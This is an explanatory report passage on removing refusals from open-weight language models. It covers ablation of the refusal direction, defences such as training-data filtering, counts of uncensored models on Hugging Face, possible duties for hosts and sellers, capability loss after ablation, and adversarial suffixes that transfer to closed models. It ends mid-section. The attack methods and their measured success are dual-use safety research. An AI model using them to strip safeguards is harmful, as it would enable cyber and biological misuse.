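The version trained with rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. A developer who chose the training data by testing the models only before ablation would have picked this version over the one whose refusals best survived ablation.

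Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signals for refusal across more of the model, so that removing one direction does less damage. Their results fit this explanation, but they measured only refusals, not how the models represent refusal internally. They also used only 50 prompts, so a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and small differences between versions could be due to chance.

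The attack may also have been weak. In this study, ablation did not reduce refusal in Qwen3 14B, which had no special protection. In the *INSEP* tests, the same model had a harm score of 0.65 after standard ablation and 0.93 under the strongest attack. The two studies measured different things, but a better attack would probably also have removed more refusals from the safety-pretrained models.

The study reports little effect on harmless prompts, which the models rarely refused before or after ablation. It did not measure how the training choices affected general ability. A developer also has to choose this approach before training the model, whereas the defence in *INSEP* needs only a small amount of extra training at the end.

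### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned dangerous information, removing its refusals cannot reveal that information. An attacker would have to teach it to the model, which should take more data and computing than recovering something the model already knows.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every training document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats, or 8–9% of the total. In the later stage of training, a milder version passed those documents to a small classifier, which allowed harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

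The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On questions about biological threats, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, possibly because models can learn general tricks for guessing the right option.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) from scientific writing about the missing subject. After 10,000 training steps, the filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training.

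#### How much resistance this is

The attack's 10,000 steps were far more than earlier defences had withstood, but they took only about 17 hours on two processors. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates the cost at about $200. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study had at least 5,000 times that much to spend.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, but they think good training material may be the bigger obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from an earlier research project, whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material might be harder still to collect, but nobody has established how much an attacker would need.

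#### Information supplied by the user

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An attacker could supply such passages by connecting a model to a search engine. This may add little risk if a person could find and understand the same pages without help, but a model might also explain them or combine information from several.

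Circuit breaking trains the finished model to scramble its activations when it processes a dangerous subject. Adding it made the model worse at using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not worked well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another project that had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any conversation, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

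Cybersecurity may be a difficult case for the same reason. Many of the skills used in an attack are also ordinary programming skills, which a developer could hardly remove from a model meant to write software. This would limit the value of filtering for models such as GLM-5.3, where the main concern is cyberattacks.

Even in biology, the boundary is hard to draw. The researchers preferred to remove too much, and they warn that losing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A model without detailed knowledge of viruses would also be less useful to people who develop vaccines. The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats, but this did not improve on filtering and often increased the models' scores.

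#### From small models to large ones

The filtered models were much weaker than the leading open models, and the researchers tested only knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. A larger model might work out missing facts from related science that the filter left in, and might learn faster from an attacker's documents. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance to tampering changes with model size.

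A result from gpt-oss gives some reason for caution. OpenAI had filtered that model's training data too, yet the version without refusals still beat the company's expert baseline on one set of biology questions. The filter may have been narrow, and OpenAI also trained the modified version further in biology, so the result does not show that filtering fails in large models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that OpenAI and other leading developers have not published precise details of what they filtered or how well it worked.

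### What a convincing test would include

Researchers can test a defence only against attacks they know about, and they often design it with those attacks in mind. A good result may then show only that the defence blocks those attacks, and a new attack may exploit a different weakness. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was vulnerable to ablation, and the defence that Kuo and colleagues trained against ablation did nothing to stop fine-tuning.

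Averaging harm scores over several attacks can hide a defence's failure against one of them. One of the earlier defences in *INSEP* had harm scores of 0.04, 0.44, 0.14, 0.51 and 0.00 under the five attacks. The average, 0.23, is less than half the 0.50 scored with no defence, but an attacker can try all five attacks and keep the one that scores 0.51. The highest score is therefore a better guide to the risk, though it is only a lower bound because an untested attack might score higher.

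Tests should therefore cover the different kinds of access that published weights provide. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, since people running their own copy of a model can change its prompts or internal representations using far fewer resources. Testers should try all three methods, as well as fine-tuning on harmless data and giving the model information it lacks. They should also combine attacks, because fine-tuning together with supplied information defeated every defence tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

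The testers should know how the defence works and have time to design attacks around it. Tamirisa and colleagues did some of this, adding attacks to their tests after finding that they broke early versions of TAR. But once developers have used an attack to improve a defence, resisting that attack is weaker evidence of how the defence will handle an unfamiliar one. An independent team could keep some of its attacks secret until the developers had finished the defence.

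Outsiders also need access to the protected model to test it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code, so anyone can try to break them. The J.P. Morgan researchers did not release their protected models, so others have to rebuild the defence before they can test it. The researchers did repeat the training and most of the attacks several times, which matters because results can vary between attempts, as they did for TAR.

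Every test should measure how much the defence impairs the model in ordinary use. Tests should also use models capable enough to be dangerous, because a defence that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

The most useful result would be the cost of removing the safeguard. Suppose an attacker can spend $5 modifying an ordinary model and then get useful answers to 80% of dangerous requests. If the cheapest attack that skilled testers can find costs $50,000 to reach the same rate on a protected model, the defence has made removal 10,000 times as expensive. That might deter a lone attacker but would not stop a well-funded group, and anyone who paid could share the modified model with everyone else.

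A measure of a safeguard's durability would apply only to the attacks and budgets tested. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* recommends limiting claims about a defence to a clearly defined attacker. Others can check a claim that a model withstood $200 of fine-tuning on a particular set of documents, but a general claim that it is "tamper-resistant" also covers attacks nobody has tried.

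## The view that hosts and sellers of modified models should carry duties

Some critics want duties for the websites that host modified models and the companies that sell access to them, because one skilled person can share such a model with thousands of people who could not have made it. These duties would apply after the developer has published the weights.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards without help, but distinguishes this from offering modified models to everyone. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says in the same article that free distribution creates obvious risks and that someone may need to raise this with Hugging Face.

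The hosts of modified models are easy to identify. The radio station WYSU (2026) pointed out that people can download them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public sites. Representative Andy Ogles had described the software as available on "kind of the black market" after members of Congress saw a demonstration of modified models in April 2026.

### How many modified models there are

Published counts differ widely, and the latest is the lowest:

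| Source | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 9, 2025 | Entries on Hugging Face that matched a list of search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Entries that a language model judged relevant, after a broader search | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags that mean someone has removed the safeguards | Over 6,500 |

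The two counts used different methods, so the lower figure for July 2026 does not show that modified models became rarer. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for terms including "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably brought in some models made for interactive fiction. Sokhansanj's total also includes repackaged copies, so one modified model could count several times. Stokel-Walker's July figure covers only models with particular tags and omits any deleted before the count.

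Of the 12,360 entries in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 3,471 were original modified models and 8,164 were compressed copies of them. The rest were harmful training data or blends of several models. The number of originals is probably the best available estimate of how many different modified models people had published on the site, although a language model sorted the entries and no human checked the results.

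The labels are mostly accurate. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models with 50 unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the 8,608 entries combined, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither figure is a number of users, because the same person or company may download a model many times.

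### A few accounts make most of the copies

Most copies exist because the original model is often too large for an ordinary computer. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed copy is slightly less accurate, but many laptops can run it.

10a Labs found that producing modified models and repackaging them were largely separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts had published originals, 61% of them only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three took requests from users and had around 3,000 public discussions about which models to convert. 10a Labs therefore calls repackaging the "narrowest point" in the supply, where action against a few accounts would affect more copies than action against the many producers.

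How much this would reduce use is less certain. Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up 47.5% of entries but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that people mostly wanted the full versions. The 10.1% figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj counted models as uncompressed unless they were labelled otherwise, and the busiest repackaging account in 10a Labs' data had 21.5% of all downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

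Repackaging is also largely automated, so another account could take over the work. One of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them modified. Its owner may never have chosen to distribute models without safeguards.

Modified models have also become easier to make. 10a Labs reports that a tool released in late 2025 lets users remove a model's refusals with a single command. People published about 89 original modified models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterwards. At least for small models, this weakens the argument that hosting matters because few people can modify a model themselves. Users without expensive hardware still depend on someone else to run the largest models.

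### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The company can act immediately against clear violations. ConductAtlas reads another clause as letting the company restrict models case by case, even when they fall outside the listed categories.

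The policy does not ban removing a model's refusals. A model that answers everything can write malicious code, but it can also write a crime novel or explain how an old virus worked, so it is debatable whether anyone designed it for attacks.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had another version on the site with its refusals removed. The creator claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders still advertised models for attacks, and one claimed to have tested theirs by using it to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

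#### Why the file does not settle the question

The main visible difference between the two versions of GLM-5.3 was how their creator described them. Modified weights do not show why someone removed the refusals, and an uploader can change a description in a minute.

Hugging Face already has uploads scanned for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans protect people who download a model from viruses hidden in the file, but they don't show whether the model would write a virus for them. Finding that out requires running the model and reading its answers. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* similarly says that the risks of AI models need more in-depth analysis than those of static content.

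Testing every model would be a large task. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, decided against it for their own research because Hugging Face had 700,000 language models by June 2024 and each took at least 10 minutes to install. Installation alone would take one machine more than 13 years, but a company with a thousand machines could install them all in about five days and would then need to test only new uploads.

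Automatic grading is less of an obstacle. Sokhansanj compared GPT-5's judgements of 300 replies with human ones, and the two agreed 99.7% of the time on whether the model being tested had complied. A host could therefore find out fairly reliably which models no longer refuse, but it would still have to decide which of them to allow.

GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* is broader on a few kinds of abuse, such as sexual images of children and violent extremist propaganda. It prohibits projects that encourage or even suggest using AI for these purposes, and GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed. If Hugging Face applied a similar rule to cyberattacks, it could remove models advertised for crime without establishing what the weights were designed to do. Uploaders would presumably respond with blander descriptions, which would still make the models somewhat harder to find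 for people who search for an attack tool by name.

### A paid service built on GLM-5.3

On August 31, 2026, three days after Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched a paid service based on a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company promoted the service for offensive security work, simulated attacks on customers' own systems and testing AI agents. Pixel Magazine's *Startup vende modelos de IA “desguardados” como serviço pronto a usar* (2026) adds that the intended customers include malware analysts, and banks and other large organisations that want to test their agents.

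Customers send requests to the company's servers, so they don't need to download the model or own the hardware to run it. This matters more for GLM-5.3 than for a small model, because GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which Cornelißen calls a brutal hardware hurdle. Pixel Magazine acknowledges the legitimate uses but points out that the same convenience makes misuse easier.

Wright thinks the company is trying to attract developers who find mainstream safeguards too sensitive. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

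A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they cannot generate images or video. The company can therefore restrict what it sells, so it is choosing to allow help with cyberattacks.

Wright calls it reckless to remove safeguards altogether in response to excessive refusals. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and AI podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in similar services. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Wright later reported that the company launched a cheaper version in October, in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use.

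Selling access to modified models used to be rare. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one modified model among the 529 models on a large marketplace for AI services. By 2026, 10a Labs described another company that offered several, alongside mainstream models such as Claude and Gemini. The company had also paid a well-known producer to make a modified model whose weights anyone could download, and other people had published 73 repackaged copies of it.

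### What the duties could be

Critics have been clearer about the lack of rules than about what the rules should say. Sokhansanj recommends liability rules adapted to decentralised AI, together with monitoring and community norms, but does not specify who would be liable for what. These are some measures that a government could require or a company could adopt:

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Main weakness |
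|---|---|---|
| Remove models advertised for attacks | Hosts | Uploaders can change the description |
| Find and remove copies of a banned model | Hosts | Compression changes the file, so an exact match will miss copies |
| Identify people before they download a modified model | Hosts | One person can pass the file to others |
| Check customers' identity and reasons for access | Sellers | Customers can lie, and independent researchers may have no employer to vouch for them |
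| Filter requests, keep logs and ban abusive accounts | Sellers | Security teams may not want to share confidential data |

The case is strongest for inference providers, the companies that run models on their own servers for customers. Even if they did not train the model, they can see requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A government could require anyone who sells a modified model with strong cyber abilities to register customers first, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some security work. Verified security teams could then keep their access.

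Customer checks would do little if the provider also published the modified weights, as the second company did. A rule for sellers would therefore have to cover the models they publish or commission as well as those they run.

The US has so far left these decisions largely to companies. At a White House summit on September 29, 2026, technology leaders signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police", according to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026). President Trump reportedly called it "morally binding". But a company whose main product is a model that doesn't refuse has little commercial reason to police itself.

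### Other hosts and private copies

People can respond to a ban by moving their models elsewhere. After changing its policy, Civitai, a website for image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to recreate real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. If 5,000 reappeared there, that is at most a tenth of those deleted. Others may have gone to places the reporter did not search, but the deletions probably made many of the models harder to find.

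10a Labs is more pessimistic about language models. One of the three main repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs says that other copies remain elsewhere. The account disappeared after 10a Labs had finished collecting data, so the data don't measure how much harder those models became to find.

Duties on hosts would not affect copies that people already have. SentinelLABS and Censys, two security research groups, observed 175,108 privately run model servers in 130 countries over 293 days, according to TechInformed. Many of these presumably ran unmodified models. The survey covered only servers that their owners had left reachable from the internet, so it missed models on offline computers.

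Removing modified copies also achieves less when the original model's safeguards are easy to bypass, because an attacker can often use the original instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the published version's safeguards 64–100% of the time. They ran the tests at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI.

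### Who else uses modified models

Duties on hosts would also affect people with legitimate reasons to use a model that doesn't refuse. According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Woodward worries about free distribution but accepts that such models help security professionals investigate flaws. The developer of a popular removal tool claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Arditi would like researchers to explore a middle course between full developer control and almost no restrictions.

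The evidence does not show what most users want from modified models. 10a Labs examined 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that used or recommended these models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but no human checked the classifications. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%. People who run a model privately, whether for research or for crime, have little reason to publish a project about it, so the sample probably misses many of them.

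A rule could treat these groups differently. A host could ask for identification only for modified versions of the most capable models and exempt small ones that people mainly use for chat or fiction. That would avoid burdening most hobbyists, but the host would need to know which models were dangerous and could not rely on the uploader's description.

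## Whether removing refusal leaves the model's abilities intact

An abliterated model is more dangerous if it stays as capable as the original. If editing the weights damages the model, the damage could act as a safeguard, because an attacker would get poor answers even though the model no longer refuses. People who use abliterated models for legitimate work also need to know whether abilities are intact, since the edit may have changed more than the refusals.

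### Scores on general tests

Arditi and colleagues gave their models the same standard tests before and after ablation. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, GSM8K of school maths problems that take several steps, and TruthfulQA of questions that tempt a model to repeat popular falsehoods. These are the scores for the largest model in each of five families, before and after:

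| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7% → 51.8% | 32.0% → 31.3% | 47.1% → 44.7% |
| Yi 34B | 74.9% → 73.5% | 65.0% → 65.5% | 55.4% → 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0% → 63.1% | 53.0% → 54.5% | 52.8% → 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 91.2% → 90.8% | 61.8% → 59.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2% → 76.5% | 75.5% → 76.3% | 56.4% → 55.0% |

The largest loss on MMLU or GSM8K was 1.4 points, and three of the five models did slightly better at maths after ablation. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

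TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Declining to endorse a conspiracy theory may rely on some of the same mechanisms as declining a harmful request. Earlier researchers saw a similar fall after removing safeguards by fine-tuning, so the cause is probably the loss of refusal rather than something specific to ablation.

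Newer models give similar results on MMLU. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8–32 billion weights after ablating the refusal direction and, as a control, after ablating a random direction. The largest change was in Qwen3 32B, which fell from 74.7% to 72.6% without its refusal direction and scored 74.8% without the random one. The other five changed by less than one point. The test used only 1,000 questions, so even the two-point drop could be chance.

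### A model with a trillion weights

The largest model in the 2024 study had 72 billion weights. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) extended the evidence to Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. They wanted to remove its refusals in cybersecurity and keep them elsewhere.

On the researchers' own prompts, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused every request for explicit content and 88% of requests for misinformation. On prompts from public benchmarks, cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%, and refusals in most other categories fell too. The edited model complied most readily with requests similar to those the researchers had used to prepare the edit, which may explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

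The edit had almost no effect on Kimi K2's general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Across all 24 models in the study, the largest drop was 2.8 points, in DeepSeek V3, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.6 points. Size alone therefore did not stop the edit from removing refusal without much loss of general knowledge.

Model size did not predict how easily refusal could be removed either. The same method reduced Kimi K2's refusals by 22.8 percentage points overall but had no effect on Mistral Large, which is about an eighth of the size. Refusals fell by 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B but only 1.4 in Qwen3 14B. When one method fails on a model, another may still work. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from Mistral Large, and Qwen3 14B lost most of its protection in the *INSEP* tests.

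All three researchers work for Cracken AI, which wants unrestricted models for authorised security work and so has an interest in finding that the edit leaves the model's abilities intact. Their only test of ability was MMLU, which a model can pass without extended reasoning.

### Losses in maths and reasoning

Tests that require several steps of reasoning show larger losses. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared several ways of removing refusal from models with 7–14 billion weights. On GSM8K, one such test, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81 points, about a quarter of that model's original score. The standard error was about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the gain but not the loss.

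The damage to the models' abilities depended heavily on the method used to remove refusal. Two methods lowered scores by an average of only 0.1 and 0.3 points across three models. Young suggests that maths is especially sensitive because a small disturbance early in a calculation can carry through to a wrong answer.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to lose ability more consistently when refusal is removed. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal directions in four of these models. Scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve 42–57%. Ablation also removed refusals less reliably than it does in models that answer immediately. The researchers conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general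 ability in reasoning models.

This study and the MMLU comparison with random directions both tested Qwen3 8B, whose MMLU score rose slightly after ablation. The two groups' edits were not identical, but their tests also differed greatly. The MMLU comparison limited the model to four tokens, which is enough to choose a letter but not to reason, so it would miss damage to the chain of thought.

The four reasoning models were fairly small, with about 7–20 billion weights, and the largest models may behave differently. But most leading models now reason before answering, so these losses are probably a better guide to current models than the 2024 scores.

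### Changes in judgement

A model can keep its abilities and still make different choices. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this by having models bet on whether shares would rise or fall over the following week. The study covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. It used the original versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B and a third-party abliterated version of each. Each version made every decision five times from the same evidence, for 21,600 decisions in total.

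Weekly share movements are so hard to predict that the task is close to guessing a coin flip. Fafuła chose it for this reason. On a task that rewards skill, a change in a model's answers could mean that it had become better or worse at reading the evidence. When the evidence hardly helps, skill cannot account for a steady difference between two versions. Suppose that shares rise half the time and nobody can tell which ones will. A model that bets on a rise 50% of the time will be right half the time, and so will one that bets on a rise 62% of the time:

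0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.5

The second model is no better or worse at forecasting. It is only more inclined to expect a rise.

The abliterated versions bet on rises more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. The market rose over the period, but both versions of each model were tested on the same market, and the gap also appeared in weeks when it fell. No version showed any skill. The abliterated Gemma seemed to earn more in rising weeks but lost more in falling ones, as expected from a model that simply bets on rises more often.

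When asked to admit a weakness in their own decisions, both abliterated models wrote more but used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. If ablation only made models speak more freely, one would expect confidence to move in the same direction in both.

The original models never refused this task, so the changes cannot come from answers that refusal had blocked. But they could come from editing the models at all, since Fafuła did not compare the abliterated models with copies edited in some unrelated way. Both abliterated models also came from one producer, whose exact method is not public. The study used a single task, in Polish, with the model playing a fund's research director. Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes that result more convincing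 than the findings about wording. A related prediction, that the original models would report very low confidence more often, failed because hardly any version did.

The shift towards optimism matters most when a model acts without supervision. If a security team runs an abliterated model as an agent, the model might more readily predict that its plan will work, and the team could not tell this from its MMLU score.

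### Willingness and ability

A model that stops refusing may still give a wrong answer. For any set of requests:

useful answers = share of requests the model attempts × share of attempts that succeed

Ablation aims to make the model attempt more requests instead of refusing them. It may also damage the model's abilities, which would lower the share of attempts that succeed. An overall success rate combines these two effects, so it cannot distinguish them.

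Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, separated the two by asking three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, to rewrite safe code so that it contained a common security flaw. The purpose was to create examples for training tools that detect such flaws. The researchers used two collections of code, and the ranges below cover both:

| Model | Refused, original | Succeeded, original | Succeeded, ablated |
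|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 0–7% | 32–50% | 25–48% |
| 7 billion weights | 5–73% | 22–94% | 89–90% |
| 14 billion weights | 100% | 0% | 88–97% |

The 14B model looked incapable until the researchers removed its refusals by ablation. The 3B model had rarely refused before ablation, so the procedure revealed no hidden ability. The 3B model often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the program.

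On one collection, the 7B model attempted about 27% of the requests and succeeded in about 81% of those attempts, or 22% of all requests. After ablation it attempted every request and succeeded in 90%. Most of the increase came from attempting more requests. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusal lets a model use abilities it already has but does not add new ones. Their tests involved only one kind of flaw in short programs and were much easier than carrying out an attack.

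*Beyond Refusal* (2026) compared original and abliterated models from the same family on other security work, finding and classifying flaws in code, and found that refusal was not the main obstacle. Both kinds of model usually gave usable answers. Removing refusal changed which tasks the model did well, but did not make it more useful on all of them.

### What general tests miss

MMLU consists of separate questions, whereas an agent may have to take a hundred steps that depend on one another. If the agent cannot correct its mistakes, it must get every step right, so a small drop in the success rate per step compounds. Suppose ablation lowers that rate from 99% to 98%. Accuracy on single steps would fall by one percentage point, but the chance of completing 100 steps would fall from 37% to 13%. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, so the effect should usually be smaller.

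David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, ran four original models and modified copies of them as agents on 30 small security tasks, five times each. The modified Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in none of its 150 runs, compared with five for the original, mainly because it often failed to use its tools correctly. Such failures ended 124 of its runs and 35 of the original's. In the MMLU comparison with random directions, ablation had left the score of Llama 3.1 8B slightly higher. Different people made the two modified copies, but the contrast shows that an MMLU score can reveal little about how well a model works as an agent.

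By contrast, the modified versions of two Gemma 4 models did better than the originals. The modified 31B version succeeded in 21 of its runs and the original in one, while the modified 26B version succeeded in 16 and the original in none. David and Gervais do not attribute these gains to the removal of refusal, because the original 31B model had not refused any task and the modified versions were also better at ordinary programming. None of the models completed the hardest tasks, which required proving that a flaw was real or that a repair worked.

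Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, used more recent models and harder tasks. They compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash with copies that other people had published as abliterated:

| Model | Test | Tasks | Solved by original | Solved by abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Exploiting flaws in web applications | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | Reproducing known software flaws | 120 | 17 | 19 |
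| GLM | Exploiting flaws in web applications | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM | Reproducing known software flaws | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it would not have been if one more pair of runs had ended in a tie. It also reversed when outside providers ran versions of the same models on the same 120 tasks with different software. In those runs, the original GLM solved 69 tasks and the abliterated one solved 56. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models, though the excerpts left out much of the text. If the originals rarely refused, removing refusal could improve their results only a little, as AISI's experience with open models would suggest.

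These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of ablation, because whoever made the copies may have changed other things too. They do show that an abliterated model can be about as good as the original at long technical tasks, or much worse.

#### Dangerous subjects

For the most dangerous requests, there is often no baseline for measuring ability, because the original model refuses to answer. The 14B model's rise from 0% to at least 88% would look like a large gain in ability to anyone who did not know that it had refused every request. Such a rise could also hide some damage. If an undamaged model that answered every request would have scored 97%, a score of 88% would reflect a loss of nine percentage points.

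Evaluators can get around this by testing harmless tasks that need the same skills, or by comparing copies of the model with refusal removed in different ways. General tests may be a poor substitute because the drop in TruthfulQA scores suggests that ablation does more damage on subjects close to those a model refuses. Nobody has shown that this greater damage extends to subjects such as biological weapons.

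### Damage as protection

Moderate damage to a model's abilities does not offset the removal of refusal. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks but attempts only 2% of them, so it completes 1.2%. After ablation, it attempts 90%, and its ability falls by 30%, from 60% to 42%. That loss is at the top of the range that Yamaguchi and colleagues typically found. The model now completes 0.9 × 42%, or about 38%, of the tasks, more than 30 times as many as before.

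Removing refusal could damage a model so severely that it becomes useless, as nearly happened to the modified Llama agent. Developers cannot rely on this damage to prevent misuse, because an attacker can discard a damaged copy and try another method. Young's results suggest that a different method may do far less harm to the same abilities, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed that fine-tuning is another option.

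Damage to a model's abilities probably protects against misuse more in some fields than in others. Someone attacking a computer system can often see that an attempt has failed and ask again. A novice following a laboratory procedure may not recognise a wrong step, so an unreliable model could waste months of work. But wrong answers about dangerous materials can also injure the person who trusts them, which makes the damage a questionable safeguard.

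Because copies vary, developers who remove refusal clumsily when testing a model before release may measure a low score and underestimate how dangerous the model is. They would do better to make several copies by different methods and judge the model by the most capable one, since an attacker would keep that one.

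## Whether attacks built on open models work on closed ones

Ablation and steering need access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use them on a closed model unless someone steals or leaks the weights.

Keeping the weights private does less to stop jailbreak prompts, because an attacker can develop them on an open model and then paste them into a closed service. If such prompts often worked there, attackers could use any open model to prepare attacks on closed ones, and private weights would offer less protection than they seem to.

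Much of the research on this question uses adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparently meaningless text that attackers add to the end of a harmful request. They find these suffixes with a computer search that uses the open model's weights. Outsiders cannot run that search on a closed model because they lack its weights, but they can try the finished suffixes on it.

### One suffix on one small model

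Each model has its own weights, so it is not obvious why text that confuses one should confuse another. One possible reason is that models refuse in similar ways. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they examined, so text that weakens the signal along one model's refusal direction might do the same in others.

They also studied what a suffix does inside a model, using one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. The model's activation along the refusal direction was high for the instructions alone and with the random text, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

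The researchers then looked at the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier text the model draws on at each point. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally focused on the harmful instruction. When the suffix was present, their focus shifted towards it and they contributed much less to refusal.

An earlier study found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm. This seems to conflict with the Qwen result, but both can be true if models represent harm and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues later argued.

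This makes transfer plausible, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said it was unclear whether attacks transfer from open models to closed ones.

### From one suffix to 40,000

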